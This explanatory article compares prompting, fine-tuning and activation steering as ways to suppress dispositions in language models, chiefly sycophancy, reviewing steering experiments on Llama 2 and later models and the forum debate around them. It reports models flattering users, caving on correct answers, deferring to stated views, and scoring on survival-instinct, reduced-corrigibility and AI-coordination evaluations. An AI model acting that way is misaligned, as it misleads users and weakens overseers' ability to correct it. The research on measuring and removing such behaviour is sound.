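# Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering compared as ways to remove dispositions from language models

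## Dispositions and the three ways to suppress them

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that their developers first trained on a vast body of text and then trained again to answer questions and follow instructions. Models come out of this training with habits, or dispositions, as well as skills. They may praise mediocre work, avoid taking a position, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. Developers have three main tools for removing such a habit. They can write instructions into the model's input (prompting), train its weights further (fine-tuning), or alter the numbers that pass through the network while it runs (activation steering).

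### What counts as a disposition

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, defines a disposition as a stable tendency in behaviour that appears across many kinds of task, regardless of the model's accuracy on any one of them. He imagines two models that both solve 70% of the problems in a coding test. One answers with full confidence and no checking, while the other plans, tests the edge cases and flags uncertainty. Most people would rather work with the second.

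*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity (the paper's word for a disposition), which is what it tends to do. Knowledge is separate from both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers.

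Capabilities and dispositions also behave differently as they grow. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, the chance of success is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the item, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong shape for a disposition, and multiply two such curves:

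$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the disposition and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their example is an agent that is fond of red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, the slightest fondness makes it pick the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds 200, only a strong fondness does. For many dispositions, then, the target is a range of strengths, and a method can overshoot it.

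### Sycophancy and its relatives

Much of the work on removing dispositions concerns sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell*, a research summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines sycophancy as putting validation, flattery or the user's presumed beliefs ahead of a balanced and critical answer. This definition covers several behaviours, which need separate names.

Factual sycophancy is agreeing with a user's error about a checkable fact. For example, a model says the capital of Australia is Canberra when asked neutrally, but says Sydney when the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". If the model gives the right answer first and abandons it when the user objects, it has caved. Replacing a wrong answer with the right one after an objection is self-correction, which is desirable.

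Social sycophancy concerns matters with no checkable answer. For example, a user asks whether it was wrong to skip a friend's wedding without a word, and the model replies that protecting one's energy is healthy. Flattery is excessive praise, such as calling a weak sonnet "stunning". Hedging means qualifying an answer or withholding a position, as when the model is asked whether the moon landings happened and replies that opinions vary. The same caution would be correct on an open question. Deference is adopting a view because the user holds it. Given the same facts, a deferential model recommends remote work to a manager who mentions liking it and office work to one who mentions liking the office.

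Researchers do not agree on what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found 44 that dealt with open agreement on checkable errors, but only one on quieter signals such as lowering the standard of feedback to suit the user. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, about 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed on whether it includes softening the tone or avoiding criticism. Benchmarks also test different behaviours, and their rankings can conflict. SycEval, which tests how models respond to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. A claim that a method "reduces sycophancy" therefore means little unless the reader knows which behaviour was tested.

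### Engaging with a view and deferring to it

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found a worse problem in the tests for social sycophancy. In their first example, a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad, and asks whether the model likes it too. A deferential model calls the poem excellent. Another might say it can see the appeal and then name the flaws, which is friendly but leaves its judgment unchanged. Psychologists call the friendly part conversational receptiveness, which means showing that one has taken in another person's view, whether or not one shares it.

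However, receptive language can score as sycophancy on the usual measures. Isley and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept those where the top comment found against the poster. They scored replies for social sycophancy on four yes-or-no indicators (positivity, validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's framing). Among replies that found against the poster, the score correlated with receptiveness at 0.64. They then had a language model rewrite the human comments in more receptive language without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

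In an experiment with 200 participants, people rated receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale. The gain was slightly larger among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. Model-written replies, which were already fairly receptive, gained only 0.13 points when rewritten. The automatic receptiveness score is rough (it correlates with human ratings at 0.48), and the experiment covers only moral advice. These limitations still don't easily explain why the rewrites changed the scores when the conclusions stayed the same. A method that lowers a social sycophancy score may therefore only make the model curt.

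To address this, they measure deference directly. The model judges each conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. A pair scores 1 if the model blames the poster more in the neutral version, 0 if it blames the poster less, and 0.5 if the verdicts match. An average of 0.5 means hearing the poster's side makes no difference overall. Three frontier models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the open-weight Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

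### Prompting

Prompting changes a model's behaviour through text in its input, without changing its weights. The text usually goes into a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the user's message. A typical instruction would be "Give frank criticism and do not praise work that does not deserve it." This becomes part of the context from which the model computes each new token. The instruction takes almost no effort to write, anyone can delete it, and it works on commercial models whose weights are not public. Sadasivan objects that such instructions are fragile and use up space in the context.

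Instructions can also change more than the developer intended. When Isley and colleagues told models to be more receptive, the deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The instruction concerned only manner, but the models' verdicts also shifted towards the user. Having the model write its reply first, then call a tool that reworded the reply while keeping its judgment, largely avoided this shift. Receptiveness still rose substantially, and the deference scores ended at 0.48 and 0.50, respectively.

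### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training the model's weights on a chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights so that the model gives those answers higher probability, token by token. To train out flattery, a developer might collect a few thousand mediocre essays, each paired with an honest review.

Such a dataset shows the model only what to do. Preference training uses pairs, a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The older form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict which answer people prefer and then trains the language model to score well with that predictor. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the predictor and minimises a single loss:

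$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta m)\right], \qquad m = \log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}$$

For a given prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model being trained assigns an answer probability $p$, and a fixed copy from before training assigns it $p_0$. The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become during training, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Taking logarithms turns "no change" into zero. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first gives $m$, the margin by which training has favoured the preferred answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The function $\sigma$ maps the scaled margin to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly.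 The minus sign and the outer logarithm make the loss small when that probability is high, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs.

At the start, both fractions equal 1, the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the frank review and halves that of the gushing one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled margin is about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to how badly the model still misorders it, so pairs it already ranks well have little effect. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

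Either kind of training can use LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which trains far fewer parameters. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes $h = W_0x + BAx$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. For a square matrix 12,288 on a side, the width of GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 4 have about 98,000 between them. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights exactly, so a developer can undo a LoRA fix almost as easily as a prompt.

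### Activation steering

Inside a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. Steering adds one more vector to it as the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The activation $h$ becomes $h'$, the steering vector $v$ sets the direction of the push, and $\alpha$ sets its strength and sign. The usual recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. One collects replies that show the trait ($D^+$) and replies that do not ($D^-$), records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

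$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands. The mean activation is (3, 1) over flattering replies and (1, 2) over plain ones, so $v$ = (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1). While writing a new reply, the model reaches the activation (2.5, 1.2), close to the flattering mean. Steering with $\alpha = -0.5$ adds (−1, 0.5) and gives (1.5, 1.7). This reduces the distance to the plain mean from 1.7 to about 0.6, and the later layers use the new activation as their input.

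Contrastive activation addition is a version of activation steering that builds the vector by averaging over many pairs of examples that differ only in the answer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested it on Meta's Llama 2 models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. When researchers build the vector from a description of a personality trait, they call it a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on preference training, presents negative values of $\alpha$ as a way to suppress traits that fine-tuning accidentally introduced.

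Steering too strongly can move the activation far from both means, as $\alpha = -3$ would in the toy example, giving (−3.5, 4.2). It can also degrade the replies of real networks. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got coherent replies up to a strength of 2, but at 4 fewer than 68% were valid. Another problem is that a difference of means picks up everything that separates the two sets on average. If the flattering replies happen to be longer and more cheerful, $v$ contains length and cheerfulness too.

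### Probes and judges

Before steering, researchers often train a probe to check whether they can detect the trait in the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the trait is present. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random case with the trait above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

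Probes can easily mislead researchers. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tried to read from a small model's activations whether it was about to give in. The probe scored 0.81 on a pilot sample of 52 episodes, but 0.53 on questions it had not seen. Each activation had 1,536 dimensions, about thirty for every episode, and with so many dimensions some direction will separate almost any labelling of the data, including a meaningless one. The same procedure scored a perfect 1.0 on an easy control, detecting whether the prompt contained an objection, so the method itself worked. Sadasivan's probe similarly fell from 0.683 to 0.516 on freshly written prompts.

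A model's replies are usually scored by an LLM judge, a second language model that grades answers against a rubric. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and again for coherence. The coherence score guards against counting gibberish as frankness. Searching a reply for the right answer is a cruder method, and it fails on replies like "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which contains "Mars" even though the model abandons that answer. Aamir and Bin Adil found that this kind of matching missed 18 to 24 percentage points of caving. Their first run with a judge also had a bug. It credited a tiny model with 100% accuracy because the code searched for the word CORRECT and found it inside INCORRECT.

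### What a fair comparison has to measure

The obvious way to compare the methods is to measure how much each one reduces the unwanted behaviour, using the same prompts and the same judge. Equal effort on each method also matters, because a steering vector tuned over dozens of layers and strengths will tend to beat a system prompt written in five minutes, and that result will provide little evidence about steering.

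A test should also cover the useful counterpart of the behaviour, such as agreement when the user is right, praise for good work, or caution on open questions. Buchan built a steering vector from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing replies, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct respond to both sides of each topic. On topics where the model had agreed with either side, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% from a similar starting level. A test confined to false statements would have missed this second fall, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. The difference between the two falls is evidence of some selectivity, the degree to which an intervention removes the unwanted behaviour and spares its counterpart. Whether the 14% fall is acceptable depends on how the model will be used.

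Capability needs separate tests of areas such as general knowledge, mathematics, code and prose quality, because a model that passes one benchmark may still have become worse at something else. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths that kept losses small on three benchmarks and still found damage on other tests.

The fourth measure is transfer to new situations, which matters because dispositions vary a great deal with the subject of the conversation. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). A fix tested only on trivia questions could leave sycophancy unchanged in the subjects where it is most common.

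### Adding a trait and removing it

Many steering experiments measure how well a trait can be added, which does not establish how well it can be removed. In the steering formula, the two differ only in the sign of $\alpha$. But every layer after the intervention is nonlinear, so equal and opposite changes to the activations can have quite unequal effects on the text.

Baselines cause part of the difficulty. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered two open-weight models towards 53 traits, with strengths from 0 to 2.5 and no negative ones. Traits that the models rarely showed, such as sycophancy, rose the most, while traits that they already showed strongly, such as empathy and resourcefulness, barely moved. The strongly shown traits resemble a disposition that a developer would want to remove, but the experiment did not test removal. A trait that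 already scores 90 out of 100 has little room to rise, so a small increase does not show how far it could fall. The rise in sycophancy does not show whether steering can remove it either, because the models rarely flattered to begin with.

Where researchers both added and subtracted a steering vector, the results were uneven. Raj had a judge score free-form answers from four models on a scale from 0 to 4. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it did not raise refusal, which scored 2.51. Hallucination, the invention of facts, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he added or subtracted its vector. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction both ways.

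Removing a disposition is not always harder than adding one. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) reports that steering with directions extracted from training gradients could reduce all five behaviours tested to near zero, but could substantially increase only two, bulleted lists and code. One explanation the paper gives is that suppression needs to break only a single pathway, whereas amplification has to beat every competing way of answering. That may well hold for bulleted lists, which a simple text pattern can detect, but flattery can take many more forms. Adding it requires only one reliable way of producing a compliment, while removing it requires blocking every way, including those that never appeared in the examples used to build the steering vector.

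## Sycophancy in Llama 2: the first comparison and a 2026 retest

An early comparison of the three methods came out of an argument in the comments on a forum post. In the summer of 2023, Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, built a sycophancy vector for the smallest chat version of Llama 2. She described the results in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Meta had used to train the model). The model called dessert at every meal a great idea when she added the vector, and disagreed with the user or declined to give an opinion when she subtracted it.

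Alex Turner, who also worked on steering, commented that she appeared to have reduced sycophancy "beyond whatever was achieved with Meta's finetuning". Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that Meta had probably never trained against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would remove it. He argued that people can easily spot this kind of flattery, so they can label examples and train on the labels. He saw steering as another way to push a model towards some examples and away from others, with no particular reason to generalise better than training.

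Turner replied that he had meant only that the vector improved on what Meta had done. But he also expected vectors to help further even after a developer had trained against sycophancy. Participants in the later debate sometimes confused the question of whether steering beats training with the question of whether it adds anything to training.

A commenter also noticed that most of Panickssery's results compared adding the vector with subtracting it, without showing the unsteered model. Panickssery then ran that baseline and found that subtraction had much less effect than addition. This was probably the most important result in the thread for anyone who wants to remove sycophancy.

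### The January 2024 forum post

The promised comparison appeared on 2 January 2024, using experiments from 2023. In *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024) reported that a sycophancy vector worked better than supervised fine-tuning or few-shot prompting (putting a few worked examples in the prompt) at making the model more or less sycophantic.

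The researchers used questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which agreed with the user. They built the vector with contrastive activation addition, recording the model's activations at the answer letter in pairs of prompts that differed only in that letter. They fine-tuned the model on the same questions to give either the sycophantic letter or the other one a higher probability. They trained only layer 15, where they also added the vector, so both methods used the same data and acted at the same place in the network. The fine-tuned models chose the intended letter on more than 95% of new questions.

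The test itself used open-ended questions with no options, such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, judged whether each reply was sycophantic. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of sycophantic replies came out as follows:

| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
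| Not trained further | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Trained against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Steering was clearly better than training at adding sycophancy (22% against 12.5%). The two methods were about equal at removing it. Training lowered the rate from 8% to 2%, subtracting the vector lowered it to 1%, and doing both lowered it to 2%.

A commenter objected that the original argument had been about reducing sycophancy, and that Greenblatt had been right about that. Fine-tuning had nearly eliminated it, and steering had added no measurable benefit. Turner replied that he had predicted only that the benefits would stack. Each method alone brought the rate close to zero, which left no room for the test to show stacking, so he offered to repeat it with harder questions. He also edited the post so that it no longer singled out Greenblatt. Turner was right that the data did not refute his prediction,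 but they did not support it either. The announcement had said "more or less sycophantic", but for "less" the advantage was only one percentage point. In a reply in the older thread, Turner made the more careful claim that steering generalised better than training for increasing sycophancy and at least as well for decreasing it.

Greenblatt also objected to training on the letters A and B and then testing on prose. This measures how well each method carries over from one format to the other, which is interesting, but a developer who wants frank replies would normally train on frank replies. He expected more natural training to work better, and suggested DPO on pairs of contrasting answers.

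Turner gave a reason the two methods might differ even on identical data. Once training has pushed the probability of A close to 1, the loss is close to zero and the example has little further effect. The steering vector comes from the difference between the model's activations after A and after B, which can be large even when the model is certain to choose A. Steering can therefore extract more from the same pair. However, adding a fixed vector at a layer is equivalent to changing a bias term, and fine-tuning could have made that same change but produced a different one. The argument is strongest when the training target is a single letter, because a full reply provides many more tokens to learn from.

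The prompting comparison was weaker. In the 13-billion-parameter model, examples of non-sycophantic answers seemed to increase sycophancy slightly, which commenters attributed to noise or badly chosen prompts. One of the post's authors agreed that nobody had optimised the prompts, and added that every condition had used a system prompt telling the model to be "helpful, honest and concise". An example answer that merely happens not to flatter anyone gives the model little clue about what it is meant to show. The post did not include a test of the obvious alternative, telling the model not to be sycophantic.

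### The published paper

Panickssery and colleagues changed most of the comparison for the final paper, published at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They replaced the few-shot examples with system prompts, used GPT-4 instead of Claude 2 as the judge, applied the vector at layer 13, and fine-tuned the entire model. The sycophancy result also changed. Training against sycophancy now had no effect on open-ended answers, while subtracting the vector more than halved the sycophancy score.

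The paper covers seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later) and coordination with other AI systems. Not all of these are worth removing, but each gives some evidence about removal. The scores below are averages over 50 replies from the 7-billion-parameter model, and a lower score means the model showed less of the behaviour.

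| Behaviour | Unmodified | Trained against | Vector subtracted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.96 | 2.60 | 3.02 |
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 0.00 | 4.28 | 0.00 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 1.60 | 2.30 | 0.96 |
| AI coordination | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.34 | 4.60 | 4.36 |

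The sycophancy scores are too odd to be strong evidence for Panickssery and colleagues' conclusion that training for or against sycophancy on two-option questions fails to generalise to open-ended ones. The paper describes a scale from 1 to 10, yet the unmodified model averages 0.58, so GPT-4 must have given many replies a zero. Training the model *towards* sycophancy lowered the average to 0.00. The highest average, 1.58, came from adding the vector to the model trained against sycophancy. The open-ended questions seem to have drawn very little sycophancy out of Llama 2, and small differences between such low averages could easily be noise.

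Training alone reached a lower score than steering alone on four of the seven behaviours, and steering did better on the other three. The largest gap was on survival instinct, which training eliminated and steering barely changed. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the loss function, and they acknowledge that better fine-tuning might reduce the vector's added effect.

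"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" compares steering with system prompts on the 13-billion-parameter model, using the average probability it gave to the sycophantic option in two-option questions. That probability was 0.63 with no intervention, 0.60 with a system prompt against sycophancy, 0.56 with the sycophancy vector subtracted and 0.55 with both. Adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60, so on this test the vector reduced sycophancy whether it was added or subtracted. The results for refusal were much clearer. Its average probability fell from 0.78 to 0.74 with the prompt, to 0.56 with the refusal vector subtracted and to 0.41 with both. Subtracting the vector was more effective than the system prompt for five behaviours and slightly less effective for two. The researchers tried several prompts, but acknowledge that more effort might have found better ones.

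Subtracting the sycophancy vector also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The team cut each question down to two options and measured the average probability the model gave the correct answer, which fell from 0.63 to 0.58. A model that knew nothing and split its probability evenly would score 0.50, so Llama 2 lost 5 of the 13 points it had above chance, though the paper treats the drop as minor. Subtraction, which a developer would use to remove a trait, lowered the score for six of the seven vectors, while addition lowered it for only two. Subtracting the sycophancy vector did slightly improve the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

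In the original post, Alex Turner wrote that he hoped and expected steering to work this well on frontier models. He later added "I was wrong!" to the copy on his own website. He and Mark Kurzeja had tried trained steering vectors on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, and at first the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10%. After an update to the models, prompting became much more effective, the vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended. The test measured truthfulness, not sycophancy, but it suggests that some of steering's early lead over prompting came from using models that did not respond well to prompts.

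### A budget for lost capability

Raj retested contrastive activation addition in November 2026 on the same seven behaviours, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. He studied how far a vector can push a model before the model gets worse at other things. SteerScope, another 2026 evaluation, compares 23 steering methods on a similar trade-off, while Raj focused on how to choose the settings for one method. His study has no prompting or fine-tuning arm, so it cannot show whether steering is better than either.

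The choice matters because a steering vector has two settings, the layer and the strength, and a researcher who tries hundreds of combinations will find some that look good by luck. Raj therefore split his 1,500 sycophancy questions, using 900 to build the vectors, 300 to choose the settings and 300 for a final test. Each question had two options, and he measured the probability that the model gave to the sycophantic one.

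He first chose the layer, judging only by behaviour. He tried every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tried nine strengths from −2 to +2 on each of the nine layers around the most responsive one. He chose the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. For sycophancy in Llama 2 this was layer 12, next to the layer 13 that Panickssery and colleagues had used. Llama 3.1 and Mistral also responded best near the middle of the network, and Qwen2.5 about two thirds of the way through.

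Next he chose the strength, and here the budget came in. At each strength the steered model took three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text). For each benchmark $k$, Raj calculated the change in accuracy and took the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, $L_k(\alpha)$. A strength $\alpha$ was allowed only if the worst of the three stayed within the budget $\varepsilon$:

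$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$$

He set $\varepsilon$ at 1, 3 and 5 percentage points in turn, and took the allowed strength that moved the behaviour furthest.

In an invented example, the budget is 3 points. At a strength of −1, sycophancy falls by 8 points and the lower ends of the three intervals are −1.8, −2.6 and −1.1. The worst, −2.6, is within the budget, so this strength is allowed. At −2, sycophancy falls by 14 points, but the lower end of the HellaSwag interval is −4.1, so this strength fails and the procedure picks −1. If every strength fails, it picks 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

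Finally, Raj froze the setting and tested it on the 300 untouched behaviour questions and on new benchmark questions. A setting "survived" if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and all three benchmarks stayed within budget. If a setting failed, he did not choose another. Testing this way is the best feature of the study, because the usual practice is to report the best setting on the data used to find it, which doesn't show how much of the result was luck.

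### How many settings survived

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases for each budget. With a budget of 1 point, the procedure picked zero strength in 32 of them. Of the other 24 settings, 9 survived (37.5%). With 3 points, 40 of 55 survived (72.7%), and with 5 points, 43 of 56 (76.8%). These percentages exclude the zero-strength cases. With those included, the 1-point budget produced a usable setting in only 9 of 56 cases (16%).

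The failures at 1 point came almost entirely from the benchmarks. The behaviour moved as intended in 23 of the 24 settings, but only 9 settings, and none of the three for Llama 2, stayed within budget on the new questions. Across the study's 109 distinct settings, the average effect on behaviour was 0.125 on the questions Raj used to choose settings and 0.124 on the final test, so luck explained very little of the effect.

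Raj warns that the 1-point budget may fail settings that do no harm, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. True accuracy is unchanged, but the 95% interval for the change still extends about one point below zero, enough for the setting to fail. The 37.5% figure therefore reflects the size of the benchmarks as well as damage to the models. This problem affects the results at 3 and 5 points much less.

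His procedure may also make steering look somewhat more damaging to capability than it has to be. He picked each layer for its effect on behaviour and only then considered capability, so he would have passed over a layer with a slightly weaker effect and much less damage.

### Checking that the direction matters

A large enough disturbance might change a model's answers regardless of its direction. To rule this out, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vector, drawing 20 of each kind per setting.

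One kind of control vector pointed in a random direction but had the same length as the real vector. He made another from the same examples by the same procedure, but swapped the positive and negative labels in randomly chosen pairs. The last kind also pointed in a random direction, but he adjusted its strength until it disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. This is the fairest control for general disruption, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts.

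The real vectors changed behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero, though individual controls varied more. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 105 of 109 settings against random vectors of equal length, in 92 against vectors matched for disruption, and in 79 against vectors with shuffled labels. Llama 3.1 had the weakest result, with 17 of 32 against shuffled labels. These counts are rough because each setting had only 20 controls, but they make it hard to attribute the overall effect to disruption alone.

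### Whether the angle between vectors predicts spillover

Subtracting a sycophancy vector might also change how often a model refuses or hallucinates. Predicting this from the vectors alone would avoid having to run the model. The natural measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed. One would expect vectors that point in similar directions to have similar effects.

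Raj tested this for all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours, at seven depths in each of the four models. He steered with one behaviour's vector and measured the other behaviour, keeping the steering strength at 20% of the typical size of the activations so that the depths were comparable. Over the 1,176 measurements, cosine similarity and spillover had a rank correlation of 0.29, which is very unlikely to be due to chance but far too weak to predict individual cases. When he ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the cosine similarity and the spillover, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

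Depth mattered more, with spillover averaging 0.036 at about 42% of the way through the network and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Three of the four models also respond best to steering at around that depth. Developers who want to know what else a vector changes have to measure it. A separate study of side effects does this on a larger scale, across 67 behaviours.

### From research opinions to politics

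The sycophancy questions came from two sources. In one, users state opinions about research on natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle language), and in the other, they reveal their politics. Raj built separate vectors from the two sources and tested each on the other source's questions, keeping the layer and strength he had already chosen.

Of the 16 combinations of model, source and direction, 14 had an effect of the intended sign on the new subject, and in 9 of those the confidence interval excluded zero. These 9 included 6 of the 8 subtraction cases but only 3 of the 8 addition cases. This is encouraging for removal, although only one of the four Llama 2 combinations was among the 9.

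Nine combinations had a reliable effect on their own subject, and in those the median share that carried over to the other subject was 46.5%. The results varied too widely for that figure to forecast what would happen in a new model. In Llama 2, subtracting the NLP vector cut sycophancy by 13.2 points on NLP questions and by 0.8 on political ones. In Qwen2.5, the same procedure had more than twice as much effect on political questions as on NLP ones. In Mistral, it made the model 2.6 points more sycophantic about politics. Both subjects also involve stated opinions and two-option answers, so going from either one to a conversation about someone's marriage would be a much larger jump.

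### Free-form answers

Raj also had the models write replies to 24 sycophancy prompts, using the settings he had frozen under the 3-point budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4, without information about which model or setting had produced it. The average score was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 with no steering, and 2.77 with the vector added.

Subtracting the steering vector moved the score by 0.94 and adding it by 0.48, whereas Panickssery had seen a larger effect from addition in 2023. Different baselines may explain part of this. Llama 2 was hardly sycophantic on the questions Panickssery and colleagues used, while Raj's models began above the middle of the scale, so his is the better test of removal. But even the steered models scored well above zero, and the effect was much larger on NLP prompts than on political ones. Raj did not check the judge's scores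 against human ratings.

The examples in both studies also suggest that steering may replace sycophancy with hedging. In Panickssery's 2023 post, an environmental scientist asks whether society should invest more in renewable energy. The unsteered model agrees enthusiastically, but with the vector subtracted it says it cannot give personal opinions. In Raj's example, a user claims that most recent research on model architectures is on the wrong track, and the steered Llama 3.1 replies that the claim is not entirely unfounded but not entirely clear-cut either. Raj picked this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and neither study measured hedging. A judge asked only about sycophancy would score such an answer well. Panickssery also found that subtracting the vector occasionally caused factual errors, because the model became more disagreeable in general.

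Some of the longer replies never ended, another failure that two-option questions cannot reveal. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 failed to stop on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj subtracted the refusal vector, and on 5 of 24 when he added the hallucination vector. He excluded those prompts before judging, so the scores for these two behaviours leave out the worst replies. None of the sycophancy replies had this problem.

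### Costs outside the budget

The budget limits losses only on the three benchmarks that Raj used to choose the settings, so he also ran the 3-point settings on two others. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.63% on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The mathematics result is alarming but imprecise. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, so each is worth 1.6 percentage points and the average loss amounts to six or seven questions. In 42 of the 56 cases, the confidence interval included no change. Averaging over the 56 cases improves precision, but by less than their number suggests, because they all used the same 64 questions. The perplexity figure is more reliable because it is based on more than 32,000 predicted tokens per model. Both averages cover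 all seven behaviours in both directions, so subtracting a sycophancy vector alone could harm performance more or less than they suggest.

The damage grew with the size of the steering vector relative to the model's normal activations. The rank correlation was 0.82 for perplexity and 0.57 for the drop in mathematics performance. A developer who needs the model to do arithmetic would have to add an arithmetic test to the protected benchmarks, and would probably have to use weaker steering that removes less of the sycophancy.

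## Fifty behaviours and the Big Five: which traits steering can move

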